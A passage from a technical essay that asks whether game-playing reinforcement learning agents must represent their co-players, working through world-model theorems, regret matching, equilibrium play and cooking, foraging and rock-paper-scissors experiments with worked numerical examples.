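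Another test would be needed to show that the policy uses a forecast. In two games, different explorers could disappear at the same square, one after staying close to walls throughout the game and the other after keeping to open ground. If the policy uses a forecast, swapping the chaser's hidden states between the games should change where it searches.

A full swap also transfers everything else in the hidden state, such as how long the chase has lasted. It would be better to change only the information about the co-player, which is easier if the network keeps it in one place. *Learning to work with others*, a UCLA dissertation on the same cooperative task, describes a design that might help, in which agents process what they see through two *attention heads*, components that select which parts of the input to use. Without instruction, one head came to focus on the partner and the other on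 the surroundings. These agents adapted to new social situations and environments better than agents with one head. Switching off or editing the partner head would be a more targeted test than deleting directions from a mixed hidden state.

Designers can also build a *concept-based policy*, which first estimates a set of named quantities, such as each teammate's position or target, and then chooses its action from those estimates alone. Training uses labels from the game engine to keep each estimate close to the truth. A researcher can then change one estimate, for instance by switching a teammate's target from the right landmark to the left one. If the agent changes its own destination to suit, it is using the estimate to coordinate; otherwise, the team must be coordinating in some other way, such as through fixed roles.

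Like tests of other built-in partner models, this test can't show what agents learn from reward alone. The estimates can also carry unintended information. If the estimate of a teammate's position is always slightly too high just before the agent turns left, the policy can learn to respond to that error. Changing the estimate would then alter this extra signal as well as the information about the teammate's position. Researchers can check for this by making changes to the estimate that are too small to matter to a sensible player.

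## The argument that competence requires a model, applied to other agents

Some trained agents hold information about their co-players, and a few clearly use it, but that doesn't show that they had to. The theorems that seem to imply this was necessary are about a single agent in a single environment, so extending the conclusion to games takes further argument.

### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, proved the oldest of these results. Their regulator chooses an action $r$ in response to the state $s$ of a system, and the two together determine an outcome $z = \psi(r, s)$. Conant and Ashby even call the system the regulator's "opponent", although their examples include air traffic and a pheasant in flight. An optimal regulator makes outcomes as predictable as possible by minimising their entropy:

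$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z) \log p(z)$$

The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator's action is a function of the system's state, $r = h(s)$. To see why, suppose that in one state an optimal regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome $z_1$ and sometimes one that leads to $z_2$. Shifting probability towards whichever outcome is already more common would lower the entropy, so the regulator wasn't optimal. All the actions it takes in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without changing that outcome.

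The function $h$ that Conant and Ashby call a model can return the same action for every state. By their definition, a robot that stands still whatever its partner does would count as a model of its partner if standing still is optimal. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects that this definition covers systems that don't use an internal model, so the theorem is no evidence that agents need one.

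The proof also gives the regulator the system's state directly, which leaves it nothing to infer. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, repaired this by splitting the agent's information into two rounds. After the first round, $x$, the agent decides what to keep in its memory, $m$. The second round reveals which of many possible decision problems it faces, and it then acts using only $m$ and this new information. Wentworth proved that $m$ must be equivalent to the posterior $P(s \mid x)$ if three conditions hold:

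- The agent acts optimally.
- Its memory holds no more information than it needs.
- For any two different posteriors, at least one of the possible problems has a different best strategy.

The hidden state $s$ can be a co-player's goal. For example, the odds that the partner at the fork is heading left are 4 to 1 after one left step and 16 to 1 after two. A robot then decides whether to enter the right-hand corridor. It gains 1 if the corridor is free and loses $c$ if it meets the partner, so entering has positive expected value if the odds are greater than $c$. If $c$ is always 1, the robot only has to remember which goal is more likely. If $c$ is sometimes 10, it also has to distinguish one left step from two. If $c$ can be any positive number, it has to remember the exact odds.

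Competence here requires information about another agent's goal. But trained networks are rarely optimal, and nothing makes them store as little as possible. A robot that kept a complete record of its partner's steps would play just as well. Without the condition on memory, the theorem implies only that the robot must distinguish histories that require different decisions.

### Coping with change

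Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider a different kind of competence, the ability to perform well after the environment changes. The environment is a set of variables that cause one another. The agent observes some of them and makes a decision, and its reward depends on the decision and the variables. The changes are interventions, such as fixing a variable at one value or shifting it, and random mixtures of these interventions.

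They proved that if an agent has an optimal policy for every such change, one can reconstruct from its policies which variables cause which, and with what probabilities, for all the variables that affect the reward. This holds for almost all environments, and the only exceptions are those with finely tuned probabilities. If the agent falls slightly short of optimal, the reconstruction is approximate, and its error grows in proportion to the shortfall.

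The proof assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its reward. This holds for a spectator who bets on a match but not for a player whose moves change it, so the theorem does not cover ordinary games.

### Reading transition probabilities from a policy

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a theorem that does cover agents whose actions change the world. By a world model they mean an approximation of the transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The theorem has these assumptions:

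- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and the agent sees the full state.
- The transition probabilities never change.
- The agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent receives a goal as an input and chooses its actions without randomness. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, such as reaching a certain state next or eventually, or a choice between several such sequences.
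- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance.

For $n > 1$, the policy then determines an estimate $\hat{P}$ of each transition probability with an error of at most

$$\left|\hat{P}(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,a)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(s' \mid s,a)\,(1 - P(s' \mid s,a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof obtains the estimate by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose a door opens with probability 0.6 when a robot pushes it, then closes again. The robot will push ten times, and its first action commits it to the goal of having the door open either at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times. The chance of at most five openings is 37%, and of at most six, 62%. An optimal robot therefore commits to "more than $k$" for every $k$ up to 5 and to "at most $k$" from 6 onwards. A researcher who sees it switch at 6 can estimate the probability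 as 6 out of 10.

For this door, the bound is 0.07 with $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$. It is also 0.07 for an agent with only a tenth of the best possible chance of success if its goals can have up to 1,001 subgoals, so long goals can compensate for a high failure rate.

The argument that competence requires a model does not apply to short-sighted agents, which pursue only goals that depend on the next state. Even an optimal policy for such goals gives no useful bound on any transition probability, because the agent has to know which action is most likely to produce the state it wants, but not how likely that action is to succeed.

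Richens and colleagues also tested the method in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's last assumption for any $\delta$ below 1. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a small average error, which shrank as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

### Adding the other players

Richens and colleagues list social cognition among the abilities that a world model supports, but the goals in their proof concern a single agent. The argument for games with several players has four steps:

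1. If the co-players' policies are fixed, one player faces a single-agent environment, the *induced environment*. Let $b$ be the co-players' joint action and $\pi(b \mid s)$ its probability in state $s$. The transition probabilities are then

$$P'(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b \pi(b \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a, b)$$

2. A player that achieves enough goals in this environment has a policy that encodes $P'$.
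3. $P'$ depends on the co-players' policies.
4. The player's policy therefore encodes something about its co-players.

The first step is standard. For example, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a theoretical framework for learning among other agents, requires that fixing some players' policies in any environment it covers produces another covered environment with fewer agents. But the resulting environment is the kind the 2025 theorem needs only if the co-players neither learn nor remember.

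### Co-players that learn or remember

When co-players learn, $\pi$ changes and so does $P'$, which violates the assumption of constant transition probabilities. Conant and Ashby allow for slow changes, but note that the regulator then needs a model that changes too. The 2025 theorem does not allow for them, so it could apply to a fully trained agent whose co-players have fixed policies, but not to agents that are still learning together.

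A co-player with memory acts on more than the current state $s$, but the formula for $P'$ still works if the state includes that memory. If the co-player repeats the agent's last move, the state must include that move. If the co-player uses a recurrent network, the state must include the network's hidden state, which the agent can't observe. The environment is then only partially observable, so the 2025 theorem doesn't apply.

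Memory can also make parts of the environment unreachable. Suppose an opponent in the repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperates until the agent defects once, and then defects forever. Once the agent has defected, it can never return to a state in which the opponent cooperates, although the theorem assumes that it can.

Competence against this opponent also has more than one meaning. With Weis and colleagues' payoffs, an agent that always defects earns 2 in the first round and 0 in the other 99. No other fixed choice would have earned more against the moves the opponent actually made, so the agent has no regret by the usual measure. But an agent that always cooperated would have earned 100 against the same opponent.

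*On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (2022) therefore defines *adaptive regret*, which compares an agent's average payoff with what it could have earned by following the best of a set of strategies from the start. If that set includes always cooperating, the defector's adaptive regret is 0.98 per round. The failure rate in the 2025 theorem similarly compares the agent with the best policy from the start, including any effect that policy has on the co-players. An agent with no regret in the usual sense could therefore still fall far short of what the theorem requires.

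### Players with one goal

The second step requires an agent that can achieve many goals, but most agents in games have only one goal. For example, Jaderberg and colleagues' agents tried to win at capture the flag, and nobody could instruct them to pick up a flag 50 times and lose it at most 20 times.

The proof uses only $n$ goals for each transition, so the theorem requires less than it appears to. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) gives the total for all transitions as on the order of $n|A||S|^2$, where $|A|$ and $|S|$ are the numbers of actions and states. With 20 states, 5 actions and $n = 50$, that is about 100,000 goals.

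An agent with a single goal still carries some information about its environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that, for a broad class of rewards, an optimal policy provides $n \log m$ bits to an observer who starts out knowing nothing about the environment, where $n$ is the number of states and $m$ the number of actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, far too few to specify the environment's 1,900 independent transition probabilities.

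These bits identify the best action in each state. In a game, they depend on the co-players only where the co-players' behaviour changes which action is best. If a hider should lock the ramp against every seeker it might meet, its optimal policy need not contain any information about which seeker it faces.

The exemption for short-sighted agents also matters in repeated games against an opponent without memory. No round affects the next, so an agent can maximise its total reward by choosing the best action in each round separately. It needs to know which action is best, but it doesn't need an accurate estimate of how often the opponent plays each move.

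### A helpful partner or a draught

Even if an agent is general enough to encode $P'$, that encoding may not be a model of its co-players, because $P'$ mixes their behaviour with the physics of the environment. Suppose a robot can push a door or wait, and it sees only whether the door opens. Its own push opens the door half the time. A partner may push from the other side, and the two pushes succeed independently. The table compares two possible partners with a draught that sometimes blows the door open.

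| Other influence on the door | How often it pushes | Chance that its push opens the door | Door opens if robot waits | Door opens if robot pushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, eager partner | 50% | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| Strong, lazy partner | 25% | 80% | 20% | 60% |
| Draught | 20% | 100% | 20% | 60% |

The last column follows from the one before it. The door stays shut only if both pushes fail, which has a probability of $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$.

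All three cases give the same $P'$. If the robot satisfies the theorem's assumptions, its policy encodes numbers close to 0.2 and 0.6. These numbers depend on the partner, so the third step holds, but they are not enough to determine whether the partner is strong or lazy, or whether there is a partner at all.

*NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) calls this problem "policy-physics entanglement". It arises for agents designed to learn a model that doesn't take the opponent's actions as input. Such a model describes how the world works against one particular opponent. In a version of rock-paper-scissors that doubles the rewards whenever someone plays paper, a model given both players' actions learned the payoffs perfectly. The error of a model given only one player's actions grew during training and ended up larger than that of a model with random weights.

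According to *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026), most existing world models treat other agents as part of the environment. This makes these models hard to use for self-play or for working out what would have happened if another agent had acted differently.

The four-step argument is much stronger when the co-player's actions are visible. If the state includes the co-player's position on a grid and its moves always succeed, the probability that the next state has the co-player one square to the left equals the probability that it chooses to move left. An agent general enough to encode $P'$ therefore encodes the co-player's policy.

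It may do so only roughly, though. If an opponent waits in ambush at a certain corner 1% of the time, the bound with $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$ allows an error of nearly 1.5 percentage points, so an agent that treated the ambush as impossible would still satisfy the theorem. The bound therefore barely constrains how the agent models rare behaviour, even though such behaviour can decide a game.

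The agent can also encode a model that doesn't appear in its hidden state. Richens and colleagues recover the world model by giving the policy different goals and observing its actions, and they don't claim that the agent uses the model to plan. If the co-player is fixed, the model may be only in the weights, so a probe on the hidden state might not detect anything about the co-player's habits even though the theorem applies.

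### Varying the partners or the goals

Varying the robot's experience by adding more goals that involve the same door wouldn't force it to separate the partner from the door. The robot's chance of achieving any such goal depends only on $P'$, so the best policy is the same for both partners and the draught.

If the robot gains a new action, calling its partner over to push, the door opens 40% of the time with the weak partner and 80% of the time with the strong one. The two partners then induce different environments, and a sufficiently general robot has to encode the difference. The cooking agents of Mon-Williams and colleagues could similarly decide which subtask their partner worked on.

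Varying the partner's behaviour also works in some cases. If the partner pushes every time in some games, the robot can learn the partner's strength from those games, and then work out from the others how often the partner pushes. Richens and colleagues make the related general point that adapting to a changed environment requires strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in the same environment.

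Richens and Everitt's theorem makes this argument precise for a spectator who bets on whether a partner will open a door alone. If someone makes the partner push, the spectator should bet that a strong partner will open the door and a weak one won't. A spectator who bets well after every such change must therefore have learned the partner's strength separately from its habits. The theorem doesn't establish this for a robot whose own push moves the door.

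When the robot isn't told which partner it has, the partner's type becomes a hidden part of the state. This again violates the 2025 theorem's assumptions, because the robot can't see the type and can't turn one partner into another. Three later papers deal with hidden states.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to agents that act partly at random, as long as $\delta$ is below one half. Above that, an agent could toss a coin between the two options of every goal and reveal nothing. The result also holds when the agent can't see the full state, but only for goals about the true state, which an agent may achieve without knowing that it has. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, it may not need to know the underlying world. The extension still assumes that every state can be reached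 from every other, which is not the case when a partner has a permanent type.

*Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, by Goyal and Yadav, shows that an agent that is optimal for enough goals must encode a model that predicts its observations. The argument uses repeated restarts, which suit games well, to recreate what the agent has seen and test the agent again. But predicting observations doesn't require a separate model of the partner.

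Nayebi's result on memory fits hidden partners best. The agent bets on what it will observe after a given sequence of actions. Consider pairs of histories that end in the same observation but make opposite bets correct, each with a probability of at least $\frac{1}{2} + \gamma$. Let $q$ be the probability that a randomly drawn pair and bet are of this kind and that the agent's memory is the same after both histories. The agent's average regret, as a share of the best possible success rate, is then at least

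$$q \cdot \frac{2\gamma}{1 + 2\gamma}$$

Suppose the partner at the fork disappears behind a wall after either two left steps or two right steps, and the agent bets on whether it will emerge on the left. The probability that it will is 94% after two left steps and 6% after two right steps, so $\gamma$ is 0.44. If the test consists entirely of such pairs and the agent's memory doesn't distinguish the two cases in each pair, its success rate is on average at least 47% below the best possible, which is no better than tossing a coin.

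A corollary covers hidden conditions that persist and change which bets are correct. A co-player's type can be such a condition, so low regret on these bets requires a memory that distinguishes the types whenever the difference matters. This is probably the best theoretical support for the idea that varied co-players make an agent track them. Its weakness is that the tasks are predictions, as they were for Rabinowitz and colleagues' observer. Nayebi acknowledges that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish states that its goals never test.

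A short search found no theorem that extends the 2024 or 2025 result to several agents. Such a theorem would have to allow for co-players that respond to the agent and state which goals or changes distinguish the co-players' behaviour from the environment's physics.

### How much an agent could need to know

Theorems about necessity give a minimum for what a competent agent must represent about other agents. Research on planning among other agents describes information that would be enough for optimal play, which gives a maximum.

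One of the richest descriptions is the *interactive POMDP*, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi introduced in 2005. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a single-agent environment in which the agent can't see the full state. In the interactive version, the agent has beliefs over pairs $(s, m_j)$, where $s$ is the physical state and $m_j$ is a model of the co-player. That model can include the co-player's goals and beliefs, which may include beliefs about the first agent. In practice, this nesting has to stop at some fixed depth.

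An agent rarely needs all this detail. Two models of a co-player are *behaviourally equivalent* if they predict the same actions in every situation that can arise. A partner may go left because it intends to get the apple there or because it wrongly believes that the right-hand corridor is blocked. If the agent will never be in a situation where these two partners act differently, it can treat them as one and still play optimally.

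*Influence-based abstraction* discards still more. It keeps only other agents' effects on the part of the world that matters to this agent, and the probability of each effect given the relevant history. One of the two partners at the door pushes twice as often as the other, so they are not behaviourally equivalent. But each opens the door 20% of the time, so they have the same influence if the door is all that matters to the robot. The robot can then play optimally knowing only that probability.

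Different things count as influence in different games. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the similar idea that the most useful thing to model about an opponent depends on the environment. Its agents combine several kinds of information, such as an opponent's next actions and a future state of the game, and learn which to rely on. They did better than existing opponent-modelling methods in foraging, a predator-prey game, a simple form of poker and a football scenario with six opponents. As with other agents that have built-in models, their results don't show whether an agent trained only on reward would have to acquire the same information.

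## When an agent can do well without modelling others

The theorems about world models define competence as success at many goals in one environment. People who build agents for games usually measure competence differently, and how much an agent needs to know about its co-players depends on the measure they choose.

### Three standards of competence

An agent's *exploitability* is the amount that the best possible opponent, knowing the agent's policy, would win against it. An agent is *hard to exploit* if this amount is small. Researchers can also measure how much an agent earns against a given set of co-players, some of whom may be weak. In cooperative games, they often measure instead how well an agent works with partners that trained separately from it.

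An agent that no opponent can exploit may still fail to exploit a weak opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, an agent that plays each move with probability 1/3 has an exploitability of zero, but its average score is also zero against an opponent who always plays rock.

Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) argue in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* that a good agent should be hard to exploit and also earn high rewards. They test agents in games of 1,000 rounds against 43 programs from two tournaments of the early 2000s. Some of these programs are deliberately weak, such as one that always plays rock and another that follows the digits of pi.

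### Equilibrium play

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Each player then has a strategy that guarantees at least a fixed average payoff, the *value* of the game, whoever the opponent is:

$$v = \max_{\sigma}\,\min_{b}\; u(\sigma, b)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the player's strategy, $b$ is the opponent's reply and $u$ is the player's average payoff. In rock-paper-scissors, $v$ is 0 and the strategy is to play each move a third of the time. An agent can follow it without any information about its opponent.

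Lanctot and colleagues trained one agent with a method that searches for such a strategy. None of the 43 programs won more than about 40 points from it over 1,000 rounds, but it won almost nothing from them.

Finding $\sigma$ involves reasoning about the opponent, since the formula takes a minimum over the opponent's replies. But the calculation covers every reply an opponent could make, without predicting which one this opponent will choose. For a trained agent, the calculation also takes place during training, and afterwards the network may hold only three equal probabilities and nothing about opponents. An agent that searches for its strategy during play, however, has to represent the opponent's options while it searches.

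Games with hidden cards give a better reply. In a simple form of poker, the opponent has a winning or a losing hand with equal probability, and the pot holds 2 chips. The opponent always bets 1 chip with a winning hand and sometimes bluffs by betting with a losing one. If it bluffs with a third of its losing hands, a bet indicates a winning hand with probability

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times \frac{1}{3}} = 0.75$$

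If an opponent is equally likely to hold a strong or a weak card and always bets the strong one, the probability that a bet signals the strong card is 1 if the opponent never bluffs and 0.5 if it always does. An agent can therefore infer something about the cards from a bet only if it assumes something about the opponent's strategy. ReBeL, the system in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020), makes this assumption explicit by using *public belief states*, probability distributions over the possible situations. These distributions depend on all players' policies as well as on what everyone has observed.

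In this small game, though, the agent can do without any such belief. Calling a bet wins 3 chips against a bluff and loses 1 against a winning hand, folding wins nothing, and the agent takes the 2 chips in the pot when an opponent with a losing hand doesn't bet. If the opponent bluffs with a share $b$ of its losing hands and the agent calls a share $q$ of bets, the agent earns on average

$$1 - b + \tfrac{1}{2}\,q\,(3b - 1)$$

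With $q = \frac{2}{3}$, the bluffing rate cancels out and the agent earns two thirds of a chip per hand against every opponent. An agent that knew its opponent never bluffed would always fold to a bet and earn a full chip per hand.

Larger games are harder to play well without beliefs about hidden cards. But an agent can base these beliefs on the equilibrium strategy rather than on its opponent's habits. A probe could then read estimates of the opponent's cards from the agent's activations even though the agent has learned nothing about that particular opponent. These estimates would be systematically wrong against someone who never bluffs.

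The guarantee holds only for two-player zero-sum games. When two cars meet on a narrow road, both drivers keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right, but the cars can collide if one driver keeps left and the other keeps right.

### Regret matching

An agent that plays an equilibrium strategy gives up the chance to profit from weak opponents. *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell) showed that an agent can gain much of that profit without predicting others' moves. The procedure, *regret matching*, needs only the agent's own payoffs and a record of everyone's past moves.

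In its simplest version, the agent calculates after each round how much more it would have earned, on average, by always playing a particular move $k$:

$$R_t(k) = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{\tau=1}^{t}\big[u(k, b_\tau) - u(a_\tau, b_\tau)\big]$$

Here $a_\tau$ and $b_\tau$ are the moves that the agent and its opponent made in round $\tau$. The agent then picks each move with probability proportional to that move's regret, and ignores moves whose regret is negative.

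For example, suppose an agent has played rock ten times against an opponent who played rock four times, paper five times and scissors once. The agent's total score is −4. Playing paper every time would have earned 3, and playing scissors every time would have earned 1, so the total regrets are 7 for paper and 5 for scissors. In the next round, the agent plays paper with probability 7/12 and scissors with probability 5/12.

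Whatever the opponent does, a no-regret agent's average payoff eventually matches or exceeds what the best single move would have earned against the same sequence of moves. If the opponent plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each, the best single move is paper, which earns 0.25 per round, the most anyone can earn from such a player. But the guarantee takes the opponent's moves as given, so an agent can have no regret and still do badly because its own play changed how the opponent plays, as happens to the defector in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

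Hart and Mas-Colell's main result concerns another version, in which the agent usually repeats its last move and switches with a probability that depends on regret. If all players follow this rule, their joint play approaches the set of *correlated equilibria*. These are patterns of joint play in which no player would gain by always replacing one particular move with another.

Hart and Mas-Colell reduced the requirements further in *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*. Each player knows only its available actions and the payoffs it has received so far. It doesn't know its own payoff function or how many other players there are, yet any limit of the players' joint play is still a correlated equilibrium.

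This is a strong case against the need for a predictive model, but not against the need for information. In rock-paper-scissors, the regrets reveal how often the opponent has played scissors:

$$\text{share of scissors} = \tfrac{1}{3}\big(1 + R_t(\text{rock}) - R_t(\text{paper})\big)$$

In the example, this is (1 + 0 − 0.7)/3 = 0.1, or once in ten rounds. The other two shares are calculated the same way. A linear probe on this agent's memory would recover the opponent's habits perfectly. The agent uses that information but never predicts a move.

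The lack of prediction has a cost. If an opponent cycles through rock, paper and scissors in order, every single move breaks even, so the guarantee is worth nothing. An agent that noticed the cycle would win every round. Several of the 43 tournament programs have patterns of this kind, and the results of Lanctot and colleagues give an idea of what they are worth:

| Agent | How it uses past rounds | Average points won per game | Largest average loss to one program |
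|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | Ignores them | −610 | 1,000 |
| Each move a third of the time | Ignores them | 0 | 9 |
| Regret matching | One set of regrets | 48 | 27 |
| Regret matching with context | Separate regrets for each outcome of the last round | 165 | 76 |
| PopRL | Recurrent network trained against the 43 programs and a second learner | 258 | 11 |
| Greenberg, winner of the second tournament | Chooses among many predictors | 288 | 4 |

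The 9 points in the second row are probably noise, since no opponent can beat that strategy on average. The last column covers only these 43 programs, and a better opponent might win more.

The agents at the bottom of the table earn the most, and one of them, Greenberg, does so by predicting its opponents. It extends Iocaine Powder, which won the first tournament. Iocaine Powder makes several predictions of the opponent's next move and derives replies from each, including replies to an opponent who is predicting it in turn. It then follows whichever approach would have done best so far. Having no regret against these opponents is a much lower standard than earning the most.

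### Conventions between familiar partners

In cooperative games, two agents that trained together can rely on a fixed convention. In a cooking game, if one agent always puts an onion on the middle counter to ask for onion soup, its partner only has to learn to make onion soup when it sees the onion. Neither agent has to work out what the other knows or wants.

Conventions often fail with unfamiliar partners, but that doesn't always mean the agent needed to model its partner. Gessler and colleagues demonstrate this with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button lights one of two bulbs, and whether the bulb's number is odd or even indicates the animal. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal.

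Bob can succeed with any Alice by checking whether the number is odd or even. But when Bob and Alice trained together as a pair, Bob learned only the bulbs that his own partner used, and he failed with other partners. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with every partner, which shows that he needed experience of more situations rather than information about individual partners.

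In the new kitchens that Gessler and colleagues designed, more experience isn't enough. Only one cook can see which soup to make. The table gives average scores for three of these kitchens, with a penalty for wrong deliveries:

| How a cook can find out the recipe | Familiar partner | Stranger | Stranger, after training on more situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partner presses a button that reveals it, at a cost | 154 | −55 | −17 |
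| The cook delivers a soup and sees whether it was right | 145 | −81 | −55 |
| The cook watches which ingredients the partner uses | 172 | 36 | 112 |

The results varied widely between pairs of strangers. In observed games, familiar partners signalled by placing ingredients on counters, while agents paired with strangers stalled or kept delivering the wrong soup.

In the second kitchen, no fixed policy can work with all strangers. One partner may use an onion to ask for one soup, while another uses it to ask for a different one. A cook that always reacts to the onion in the same way will fail one of them. It has to try something, see whether the delivery succeeds, and remember what this partner's signal meant. Working with strangers here does require information about the particular partner. However, none of the four training methods that Gessler and colleagues tried produced agents that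 could learn a partner's signals well, so the results don't show that training on reward would teach agents to do this.

### The value of adaptation

How much does an agent lose by treating all co-players alike? Let $\theta$ be the co-player's type and $u(\sigma, \theta)$ the agent's average payoff from strategy $\sigma$ against that type. The *value of adaptation* is

$$V = \mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[\max_{\sigma} u(\sigma, \theta)\Big] - \max_{\sigma}\, \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[u(\sigma, \theta)\big]$$

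In decision theory, the expected value of perfect information is the difference between what the agent earns if it knows each co-player's type and plays the best reply, and what it earns from the best single strategy for the whole mixture of types.

In one example, an agent plays rock-paper-scissors against two types of opponent, which it meets equally often. One type plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The other type favours scissors in the same way.

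| Agent's move | Against the rock type | Against the scissors type | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Paper | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Scissors | −0.25 | 0 | −0.125 |

The best single strategy is to play rock every time, which earns 0.125 per round. An agent that knows its opponent's type plays paper against the first type and rock against the second, and earns 0.25 per round. The value of adaptation is therefore 0.125 per round.

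If competence means coming within 0.125 of the best possible payoff, an agent can be competent without telling the two types of opponent apart. Under a stricter standard, it must act differently with each type, because an agent whose moves don't depend on the opponent's type earns at most 0.125 on average. If nothing the agent currently observes reveals the type, the difference in its actions must come from its memory.

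If every opponent is the rock type, always playing paper earns the full 0.25, and adapting adds nothing. Training can build this habit, which suits the rock type, into the weights, so the hidden state has nothing to track. If nine in ten opponents are the rock type, always playing paper earns 0.2, and adapting adds 0.05.

These figures apply only when agents are judged by how much they earn against given co-players. An agent that always plays rock earns half of what is possible against these two types, but it is as exploitable as an agent can be.

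### When tracking pays

The example also indicates four conditions under which an agent gains from tracking its co-players (here, using its memory to tell them apart).

Adaptation has value only if the co-players differ, as the case of a single type shows, and if the best reply differs between them. Suppose the second type also favoured rock, playing it 60% of the time and the other moves 20% each. Paper would be the best reply to both types although they differ, so the value of adaptation would again be zero.

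An agent needs to remember its opponent's type only if it can't tell the type from what it currently observes. If the scissors type wore a red badge, the agent could play rock whenever it saw red. Its behaviour would then depend on the opponent's type without the agent having to store that type in memory.

Finally, there must be *time to learn the difference and act on it*. Each rock that the agent sees doubles the odds that it faces the rock type, each scissors halves them, and paper leaves them unchanged. Switching to paper pays only if the odds are better than 2 to 1, so rocks must outnumber scissors by at least two. An agent that updates its odds correctly and picks the best move would earn:

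| Rounds observed so far | Expected payoff in the next round |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.141 |
| 5 | 0.164 |
| 10 | 0.190 |
| 20 | 0.218 |
| Type known | 0.250 |

Tracking yields no gain in a two-round game, even though the value of adaptation is 0.125. After 20 rounds, it yields about three quarters of the possible gain.

Tracking can also hurt an agent that is wrong about which types exist. An opponent who always plays paper looks equally likely to be either type, since both play paper a quarter of the time. The agent's odds for the two types therefore never change, so it keeps playing rock and loses every round. An agent that uses regret matching would soon play only scissors. An opponent can influence even an accurate tracker. In experiments by Weis and colleagues, for example, a new agent learned to exploit the way a frozen one adapted.

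### How the conditions compare with the experiments

The results of Lanctot and colleagues support the first condition. They trained a recurrent agent with IMPALA, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The agent won 16 points per game from the 43 programs after training against another learner of the same kind, and 220 after training against the programs themselves. An agent that trained on only 33 of the programs still won 120 to 130 points from the other ten, so it had not just memorised a reply to each program. Some of the gain could come from tricks that work on many of them.

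The researchers also added a training task in which the network had to identify its opponent. This raised winnings by only 11 to 16 points per game. The network had apparently learned most of the information it needed about its opponents from reward alone.

The cooking experiments of Mon-Williams and colleagues illustrate the second condition. When their agent was fast enough, it settled on a policy that did not depend on its partner's speeds.

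Petran and Edelkamp found something similar with foraging agents that have a built-in forecast of where the opponent is going. On a map with food packed closely together, the forecast added at most 0.23 pieces of food per game wherever ordinary training worked. An agent that loses a race to one piece on this map has another close by, so its best move seldom depends on where the opponent is heading.

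Petran and Edelkamp also tested whether the difference has to be hidden. On a map with scattered food, they replaced the forecast with zeros after training. In the versions where ordinary training worked, agents that could see two squares lost 1.10 pieces of food per game, and those that could see five lost 0.48. We would expect this if a forecast matters more when the agent sees less.

Lost information may not account for the whole drop, because zeros are also an unfamiliar input. With the shorter view, the altered agent did worse than an agent that had never had a forecast.

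A higher reward for agents with an opponent model doesn't by itself show that tracking the opponent helps. In the same study, with a different training setting, the forecast's advantage over the plain agent grew from 0.71 to 1.50 pieces of food as agents could see further, which seems to contradict the condition above. But the plain agent had trained badly in this setting, and more than half of the larger advantage remained when Petran and Edelkamp replaced the forecast with zeros. Much of the benefit therefore came from steadier training, not from knowing where the opponent was going.

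The experiment by Weis and colleagues combines the first and third conditions. Their agents learned to cooperate only if they met varied opponents and had to work out whom they were playing.

There is less evidence on the effect of time. The capture-the-flag agents that lost to two testers had only five minutes per game to learn about them. Regret matching allows a cleaner comparison. When Lanctot and colleagues kept separate regrets for each outcome of the last two rounds, rather than of the last round alone, average winnings rose only from 165 to 175 points, and the largest loss to one program nearly doubled. Two rounds have 81 possible outcomes, so each comes up about 12 times on average in a 1,000-round game, which gives the agent little to learn from.

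Some findings don't fit these conditions well. Mon-Williams and colleagues' probes decoded partners' speeds better from the single-partner agent, which had nothing to gain from tracking them, than from the agent that had met many partners but couldn't assign them work. The conditions cover only information that increases reward, but a network can also retain information that doesn't, because its activity reflects its observations.

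In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a probe for whether the seeker could see the hider did better on the slow hider, which almost never escaped, than on the fast one, which earned points directly for staying unseen. If reward alone decided what a network represents, the fast hider should have had the clearer representation. These hiders had no memory, however, so the probes measured perception rather than tracking.

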